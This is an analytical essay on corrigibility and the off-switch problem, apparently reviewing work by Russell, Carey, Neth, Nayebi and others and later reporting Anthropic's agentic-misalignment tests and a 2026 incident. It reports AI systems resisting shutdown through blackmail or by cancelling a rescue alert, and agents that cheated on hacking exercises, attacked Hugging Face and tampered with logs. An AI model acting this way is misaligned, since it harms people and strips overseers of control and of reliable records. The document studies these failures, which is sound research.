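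Russell made a similar point in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He treated "do nothing, keep observing" as another action that the robot could propose. If observing might do harm, for example because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask first. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell couldn't see the problem. Yudkowsky answered that the robot will eventually stop observing and act, and that it can defend itself from the start so that it is still running by then.

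Both sides can be right about the watching, because the danger lies in what the robot does afterwards. If R₂ or R₃ is the true function, people get 95 points instead of the 60 they would have managed by themselves, so they gain from the robot's refusal to be switched off. But if the true function is missing from the robot's list, and the robot's favourite outcome scores 0 under it, people lose 60 points when the robot disables the switch. Disabling it is better for them on average only if the chance that the list includes the true function is above 63%. If the robot's favourite outcome kills everyone and scores −10,000, that chance has to be above 99.6%.

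Shah later defended the agent's refusal to be switched off. A toddler in a tantrum may wish its parents were dead, he argued, but parents who did exactly what was best for the toddler wouldn't kill themselves. He also expected a powerful agent with a correct model to be very patient about learning. If it has a billion years to shape the universe, spending a thousand of them on one question is worthwhile whenever the answer has more than a 1 in a million chance of doubling the result. But he accepted that an agent people can't switch off leaves its designers less margin for error.

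Like Russell, the AI researcher Ivan Vendrov objected that the AI in Yudkowsky's example assigns zero probability to the true human reward function. Once the designers correct that, the AI resists shutdown only because it expects people to do worse without it. Either it is right, and shutting it down would be bad for people by their own standards, or it is mistaken. Vendrov expected more capable AIs to make fewer such mistakes. He worried more that companies would choose systems for their ability to act rather than for the accuracy of their beliefs.

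A commenter replied that greater intelligence helps an AI correct only what it already counts as a mistake. If its prior and observation model lead it to the wrong values, it won't regard that conclusion as a mistake. Christiano answered more generally that uncertainty doesn't make an agent accept correction once it has updated on all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that would find the right values given unlimited data. Many researchers expect such a procedure to be very difficult to design, and they want agents that accept correction because they might then not need one. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about the reward doesn't remove that need. Vendrov largely agreed, and thought their remaining difference was about how best to explain the problem.

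Vendrov's defence restores Shah's conclusion by again assuming that the agent's belief is correct, so it doesn't protect people if the belief is wrong. Yudkowsky made the same complaint to Russell, saying that if the designers left one line of code out of an otherwise perfect system, the system wouldn't let them add it later.

### A switch for the case where the belief is wrong

Carey argues that a shutdown button is a last resort for when every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on what the agent believes. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out the usual conditions for this. The agent should shut down when people ask, should not try to stop them from asking, and should have no incentive to shut itself down. It should also build only successors that shut down when asked, and otherwise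 carry out its task.

In Carey's simplest game, an unknown number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it gains 2 points if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. There is a 90% chance that the agent has the right formula. Otherwise, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the agent calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

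An agent with the wrong formula always takes the risky action, whatever people tell it to do. This loses 50 points only when θ is 1, so the chance of that loss is 10% × 50% = 5%, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since people can't gain more than 2 points in the other cases, no strategy gives them a positive average.

Adding a shutdown button between the risky action and its result makes no difference. The faulty agent expects 54 points from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the command. The button works if designers program the agent to obey it without calculating whether it should. People can then order the safe action and press the button if the agent takes the risky one anyway. They get 1 point from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

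But the faulty agent may find a way around the button, as it does in Carey's next game, and the loss of 2.5 points then returns. Carey considers two ways to prevent this. One is to give the agent a large reward for shutting down, but a working agent then shuts down too, and people get nothing. The other is to give the agent, when it shuts down, whatever reward it would have expected from carrying on, so that it has nothing to gain from avoiding the button. This works if avoiding the button would leave the agent slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the agent slightly better off, for example because the agent can use parts of the button for something else. If shutting down and avoiding the button are worth exactly the same to the agent, nothing determines which it will do.

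Carey also shows how an agent can pass a test of its model and still ignore its off-switch. The robot that Milli and colleagues tested obeyed its first few orders while it checked whether its model could explain them. Suppose a robot that runs this check has two actions, one good and one bad, but its software gives both the same name, and it always performs the bad one when it acts on its own. When people order the good action, the robot records an order it expected. It therefore concludes that its model is accurate, stops obeying and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, people can no longer stop it.

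Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify completely, that overrides the rest of the system. Even if the agent's prior, reward formula or list of actions is wrong, the agent should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thought such a system was feasible within the assistance-game framework, but his paper doesn't provide one.

### When the person and the agent know different things

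An agent may also refuse to defer when its prior is correct and the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

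| The person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0, agreeing is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, agreeing is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so always waiting is worth 1 on average.

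The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average across the two systems. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so they agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. Modern code is then worth 2.5 on average. This plan is worth 7/4 overall, and Garber and colleagues show that it is the best available.

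An assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. A fully updated agent therefore never needs to defer if it has a correct belief about human preferences and knows all the other relevant facts.

Between these cases, changes that look like improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only whether the version begins with 1 or 2, and together they earn 1 point on average. If the person can see the full version number, the best plan earns 4/3 points, but the assistant now runs one kind of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. Even letting it send one more kind of message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

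This happens because waiting is a signal. In the first example, the person can infer from it that the code is modern, but couldn't if the assistant also waited when the code was legacy. Some of the same effects appear even when the person ignores the signal, so better coordination isn't the whole explanation. The conflict between usefulness and deference in this game comes from poor communication, since always deferring becomes optimal again if the assistant can report everything it sees. In the first example, the assistant would then say which code it has and the person would agree only when the code fits, which is worth 2.

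Garber and colleagues' results cover a single decision and assume the agent loses nothing by asking. A household assistant can usually say which code it has, but an agent proposing a new drug based on a million simulations can't pass on everything it knows, so the conflict is likely to be sharper in the drug case.

### Two assumptions behind the theorem

Neth makes two objections to the link between uncertainty and deference. The first is that the agent may not want to learn. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected reward, and that it is certain it will keep doing so and will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid new evidence because it might mislead them, and agents that use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure can also avoid it. Designers who adopt a cautious rule because they distrust the prior may therefore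 weaken the agent's reason to listen to people.

It is also a strong assumption that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can only approximate it, and a sophisticated agent would know this about itself. According to Neth, if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it maximises expected reward by turning down free information.

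Neth's other objection applies to agents that meet all of Good's conditions. Suppose Rob is in the confident case, with a range from −10 to 90, and there is a probability ε that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking when Alice's error rate, ε, is above about 1.2%. In the uncertain case, where the value ranges from −40 to 60, Rob would keep asking until ε reached about 31%. Whether a given rate of human error stops the agent from asking therefore depends on the agent's prior.

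An agent can want to hear people's answers and still overrule them. By Good's theorem, hearing Alice's answer never reduces the expected reward if Rob can then choose freely. Deferring removes that choice, so Rob can refuse to defer without violating the theorem. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after Alice said no. Rob would then be 84% sure that she doesn't want it, but booking a hotel she dislikes would lose her only 5 points, while not booking one she wants would lose her 45 on average.

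Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't achieve its purpose. Designers wanted to avoid having to specify the right reward function by building an agent that would defer to people. But if people's signals can mislead the agent, whether it defers depends on its prior, and the right prior may be just as hard to specify as the reward function.

### Unsafe or merely efficient

If the prior is exact, an assistant that acts without asking does what is best for people on average. In the file-deletion game, the worst result of acting alone is a loss of 1 point, when legacy code fails on the new system. If that failure lost 10 points, the assistant would no longer run legacy code without permission. Its best plan would be to discard legacy code and ask about modern code, which is worth 1.25 points. It seems odd to call an assistant dangerous when it has the right values for every outcome and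 acts alone only if little can go wrong or asking would help too little.

Neth points out that the same reasoning applies when the stakes are much higher. Russell imagined an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. If the AI were confident enough in the plan and slightly unsure whether people's answers reflected what they wanted, it could go ahead without asking. Neth thinks even one such case could be catastrophic if the change were irreversible, and sees no good reason to expect them to be extremely rare, since people often send misleading signals.

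The hotel example shows the value of a rule requiring Rob to ask Alice before booking. Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time and Rob's range is −10 to 90. If that range is correct, the rule lowers the average from 40 to 39.68, a loss of 0.32 points. If a programmer reversed a sign and the true range is −90 to 10, booking at once averages −40 and asking first averages −0.32, so the rule saves 39.68 points. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of that mistake is above 0.8%.

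I think this is enough to justify a compulsory rule for most powerful agents, because nobody could claim to be more than 99.2% sure of a prior over everything people want. The argument is weaker for the toddler's car, where the person is much more likely to be wrong than the machine. It also assumes that the agent can still ask. If the agent has to act within a second to prevent an accident, requiring it to wait for an answer could do more harm than a bad prior.

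### Designs that do not rely on the prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate objective that outranks what the agent believes people want. The agent has five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for permission.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that the lower objectives can't outweigh the higher ones. For example, the weights could be 40, 30, 22, 21 and 1, with task rewards between −5 and 5 as in the file-deletion game. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective and acting alone scores −1, which puts waiting 80 points ahead on that objective. Acting alone could gain at most 44 points on truthfulness, 21 on keeping options open and 10 on the task, a total of 75, so the agent waits.

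Nayebi proves that this agent always waits for permission in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, whatever the agent and the person each know and even if the person makes mistakes. The prior over human preferences affects only the last objective, so an agent with a wrong prior still asks, though it may propose something bad. In the original off-switch game, by contrast, whether the robot defers depends on how uncertain it is and how reliably the person chooses.

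The agent doesn't have to lose much by always waiting. In the file-deletion game, waiting silently is worth 1, compared with 7/4 for sometimes acting alone. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages, and if it reports which code it has, waiting is worth 2. The agent still loses value by waiting when it knows too much to explain.

Nayebi separates the objectives because of a negative result about agents with only one objective. In the problems he considers, the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward, and some catastrophes score as slightly good. No single reward function of the usual kind makes an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions across all such problems. This counts only weakly against Shah's reply, because an agent that scores catastrophes as good doesn't have a correct belief about what people want. But it shows that an agent with a wrong belief needs more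 than its ordinary reward to keep it under control.

Designers would probably have to train the five objectives from data, and Nayebi also covers objectives that are only approximately right. The chance that the agent acts alone, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the errors in its objectives and its planning. With the weights above, an error of 0.1 in the total score allows failures in up to about 15% of rounds, even if the agent plans perfectly. The error also has to stay within 0.1 in every possible situation, including ones unlike any in the training data. So designers no longer have to get every human preference right, but they do have to teach the agent what counts as waiting, lying and keeping a switch working. Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure for agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

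A very different proposal, from *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024), is to give an AI the single final goal of being shut down, and to put barriers in its way that people remove once it has completed their tasks. Shutdown is easier to define than human preferences, and an AI with this goal has less reason to gather resources or protect itself. But the design deliberately breaks the condition that an agent should have no incentive to shut itself down. The AI has a reason to misbehave if that looks like a quicker way to get people to press the button than finishing the task.

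An agent that always waits for approval can still do harm if the person approves a bad plan. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent, since an agent can obey every command and leave people worse off, or help them while refusing to shut down. His own agent is guaranteed to do no harm on average only if shutting it down is harmless on average and the person stops it whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown on the available evidence. In the file-deletion game, a person who approves everything gets half a point on average, whereas refusing the wrong proposals would have earned 1 or 2 points. In the hotel example with the reversed sign, approving everything loses the full 40 points, the same as if Rob had never asked.

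## Checking whether a real system meets the condition

Suppose a company says its kitchen robot meets Shah's condition, meaning that the robot holds a correct belief about what people want and acts on that belief. A buyer has to judge this claim by the robot's predictions, answers and behaviour. Reading the prior can't confirm it, because a prior that looks sensible can still lead to the wrong meal, and a robot that learned everything from data may have no written prior to read.

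### Three checks and what they miss

The simplest check is to test whether the robot's predictions are calibrated on choices it has never seen. A robot that passes can predict people's choices, but it may still be wrong about why they make them, like the robot that mistook giving in to temptation for a love of cake. Choices made on ordinary evenings also provide little evidence about the unusual plans that a robot might find by searching for the highest reward.

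Another check is whether the robot applies background facts in unfamiliar situations. A tester might offer it a cleaning fluid that improves the flavour of soup, or a recipe that works best with the kitchen's air vent blocked. A robot that has only learned to avoid bottles labelled "poison" would fail. But the tester can try only situations that someone has thought of. Even if the robot passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it cooked one dinner in each of a million homes, that could still mean almost 1,000 poisoned dinners.

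The tester should also compare what the robot says with what it does. If it says that people would hate to be poisoned but uses the cleaning fluid anyway, giving it more information about human preferences won't fix the problem.

The third check measures the gap between the learned reward and the true one as the robot optimises harder. Suppose the robot has an hour to divide between cooking and cleaning. The person values an hour of cooking at 2 points and an hour of cleaning at 1, but the robot has learned the two values in reverse. It starts out idle and adds work in the mixture that raises its learned reward fastest, two minutes of cleaning for every minute of cooking. Once the hour is full, with 20 minutes of cooking and 40 of cleaning, the true reward has risen from 0 to 1.33. The robot can then raise its learned reward only by replacing cooking with cleaning. It ends up cleaning for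 the whole hour, and the true reward falls to 1.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains such falls in the same way. At first, a roughly correct reward function pushes the agent in a direction that also raises the true reward. Then the agent reaches a limit on what it can do and has to change direction, which may lower the true reward. The researchers looked for this pattern in small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and worlds with randomly generated rules. In each, they blended a true reward function with an unrelated one in varying proportions and had an agent optimise the result more and more strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A fall was less likely when the learned reward was close to the true one, and more likely under stronger optimisation.

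A robot tested while it is still filling its hour would therefore pass, but a more capable version with the same reward function might not. Karwowski and colleagues could also see every fall because they had written the true reward function themselves. A tester who wants to know what real people value can rely only on their choices and judgements, which can also be wrong.

### An assistant that infers which house to build

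In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) came closest to building the assistance game on a large scale. They used a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks. The pair gains 1 point for each correct action and loses 1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

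There are too many possible houses for any computer to store a probability for each, so a neural network uses everything the two players have done so far to estimate how likely each location in the finished house is to contain wood, stone, or nothing. Because each block scores separately, the assistant can calculate the expected reward of placing one from these estimates alone. If wood has a 70% chance at an empty location, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If wood has a 40% chance, placing it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait. This shortcut wouldn't work for goals that depend on how the parts fit together, such as a house that people can escape from in a fire.

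The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant combines both predictions with tree search, the planning method AlphaZero uses to play chess and Go. It simulates many possible sequences of moves, drawing the person's moves from its predictions, and favours the actions with the highest expected reward.

Separating prediction from planning made a large difference. A standard learning algorithm had to learn both at once from the score. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Even after the researchers adjusted its rewards and training, it built only about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero with the same simulated person. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the person from building so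 that it could place the blocks itself.

Training the assistant required a simulated person, so the researchers compared eight models of human behavior with recordings of five real people over 18 building sessions. The two models that assumed people choose nearly the best action predicted people badly. When people built alone, the better of these two typically gave the action a person took a probability of about 0.1%, while the best model trained to imitate the recordings gave it about 15%.

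That imitator built poorly, though, because its small errors accumulated. After ten minutes it had finished 41% of a house, while real people had finished 80%. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted single actions slightly less well but finished 75%, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. So the model that best predicts a person's next action may not be the best at predicting what the person will have done ten minutes later.

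The final test involved 16 people. Each built one house for practice, then built it again alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

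These results show that an agent can infer a detailed goal from behaviour and act on it usefully while it is still unsure. But the game gave the assistant a nearly exact prior. The houses in the final test were new to it, but they came from the same collection as those it had trained on. Nobody has a comparable collection of complete human preferences to train a general assistant on. Mistakes in the game were also easy to undo, and the score covered everything that mattered. The assistant couldn't hurt anyone, so the experiment didn't test whether it would learn that people don't want to be hurt.

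Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a person with a task, the assistant would have to work out what the task was, and another model would judge the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the simulated person, because the judge would penalize deception. A collection of task descriptions would replace the collection of houses. The assistant's idea of what people want would depend on which tasks the designers included and on what the judge overlooked.

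### What language models know about human preferences

Unlike AssistanceZero, most language models learn to predict text, and developers then train them further on examples and feedback. Developers don't specify candidate reward functions for them, and no separate part of the program maximises expected reward. A tester therefore has to infer a model's beliefs about human preferences from its answers and actions.

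In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's answers showed that part of the alignment problem was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. That part is specifying a function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person could. Barnett distinguished this from building a machine that merely understands human values, since such a machine might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and he expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

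Barnett relied on how GPT-4 behaved in practice, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate on judgements the model hasn't seen. A good test would also record the model's probabilities. Suppose 70% of people approve of an action. A model that answers "people approve" agrees with the majority, but if it is certain that each person approves, it is wrong about three people in ten. An agent acting for one of those three would confidently do something that person objects to.

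Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, and getting it into the machine's predictions isn't enough. Nate Soares thought that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does not specify what a powerful machine can safely optimise. A machine might handle every familiar dilemma sensibly and still go wrong in a future that no dilemma describes.

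One critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. A defender of Barnett's view answered that a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and thinks more slowly than the machine, whereas a language model can be part of the machine that decides. Another participant argued that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including harmful ones. On that view, progress in understanding people helps only if it makes good goals easier to specify relative to bad ones.

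Barnett's evidence supports the step in Shah's argument where the agent learns that people don't like to be killed. Yudkowsky's reply concerns a different step, whether the agent acts on what it knows. Shah could assume it does, because a value learner by definition maximises expected reward under its belief. A language model isn't defined that way, so only evidence can show whether its knowledge controls its actions. A defender of current training methods likewise asked critics how they could know that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without having them.

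### When a model has a reason to do harm

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested this with 16 language models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at an invented company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then read emails revealing that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model with a system that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that only blackmail would prevent the replacement.

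In 100 trials per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle 96 times, GPT-4.1 80 times, Qwen3-235B 9 times, and Llama 4 Maverick never.

A more extreme version is close to Shah's example. Kyle is stuck in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him. An alert goes out to the emergency services, and the model can cancel it, although its instructions allow this only for false alarms. Anthropic excluded any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when it had no reason to want Kyle dead, since such a model might have misunderstood the situation. Of the ten models left, seven cancelled the alert in more than half of their trials. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 94%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about zero.

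These results are mainly evidence about what makes a model choose one action over another. The models that stayed in the experiment almost never cancelled the alert without a reason, so when they did cancel it, they probably knew what that would do. In their written reasoning, GPT-4.5 called cancelling a strategic necessity "despite the severity", and Grok 3 Beta described blackmail as "risky and unethical" before recommending it. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, even though the emails about the affair were still there.

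The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, and the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. A similar instruction about confidential documents reduced leaks to a supposed competitor from 96% to 75%. The instructions left little doubt about what the company wanted, so uncertainty about its preferences can't easily explain the remaining blackmail and leaks.

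Several other explanations could account for part of the results. One is that a model might have pursued the goal in its instructions too single-mindedly, like the machines with fixed objectives that Russell criticises. That fits GPT-4.1, whose blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when it had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's aims. It explains much less about Claude Opus 4, which still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of trials.

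Mistaken beliefs also contributed to some extent. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others didn't trust the emails about the replacement, or made up rules that allowed them to protect themselves. Better information might have prevented some of the blackmail, though it is hard to see how a false belief about the replacement could justify letting Kyle die.

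The models may also have suspected a test. To check, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real before acting. In 500 trials, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and that it was an evaluation 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the trials it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it thought the scenario was a test. But what a model writes about its situation may not reflect the reasons for its choice. Being asked the question also seems to have changed its behaviour, since these figures imply an overall blackmail rate of at most 30%.

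The percentages don't estimate how often models would do such things in ordinary work. Anthropic revised the scenarios repeatedly to provoke misbehaviour in two of its own models and removed the harmless alternatives. When it published the results, it knew of no such case in real use. The experiments still show that a model can pass a test of whether it understands that people don't want to die, and then let someone die when given a reason to.

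### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from the research group Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate closed environment, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs.

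According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI had first said the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked.

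The agents could already obtain the answers, so that motive is puzzling at first. One explanation, from commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, is that the agents seem to have assumed OpenAI's version of ExploitGym rejected answers found by an unintended route, as the published version does. If OpenAI was using a version without that check, the agents kept going because of a reasonable but false belief about the scoring. That belief can explain why they wanted to know more about the scorer, but not why they were willing to attack another company to find out.

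Some evidence suggests that the agents could recognise what was wrong with the attack. One noticed what another agent was doing to Hugging Face, called it "malicious activity" and stayed out of it. A different agent uploaded a malicious dataset but vetoed a plan to trick people into helping. These two cases show that agents in the same incident refused different things, but they don't show what the other agents believed.

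The exercises may have encouraged the attack. They told the agents to hack, and by one estimate 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the intended route. An agent given an impossible exercise could score only by cheating. Agents may also have treated approval from others on the message board as permission. But an agent that cared about what its developers wanted would have had good reason to report an impossible task before attacking anyone.

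METR's investigators couldn't run new tests on the model responsible for most of the activity, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the root causes. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, whose summaries tended to be sympathetic to the agents. According to noze, about 7% of the transcripts examined contained fakery, which is a problem for any check that relies on an agent's own record of its reasoning. The motive METR reconstructed is the best available account of what the agents were trying to do, but it doesn't explain where that motive came from.

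The incident is clearer evidence about the gap between a measured reward and the true one. A score on hacking exercises measures hacking skill reasonably well as long as agents attempt the exercises. These agents pursued the score in ways its designers hadn't intended, and harmed a company unconnected to the test.

### Testing agents together

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through their message board, so a tester also needs to know how an agent behaves when it can see what other agents do. An agent might never cheat when it works alone, but start cheating after it sees a teammate's cheating accepted.

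A change in the agent's beliefs could explain this. An agent that sees cheating accepted has some evidence that the people in charge don't mind, and a value learner should take that into account. If they really don't mind, the agent isn't doing anything wrong. The tester could learn more by letting the agent see a teammate's cheating rejected. If it still cheats, it may be copying a method it has seen, or it may give the score more weight than the rules. In either case the agent would be failing to act on what people want, and teaching it more about human preferences might not correct that.
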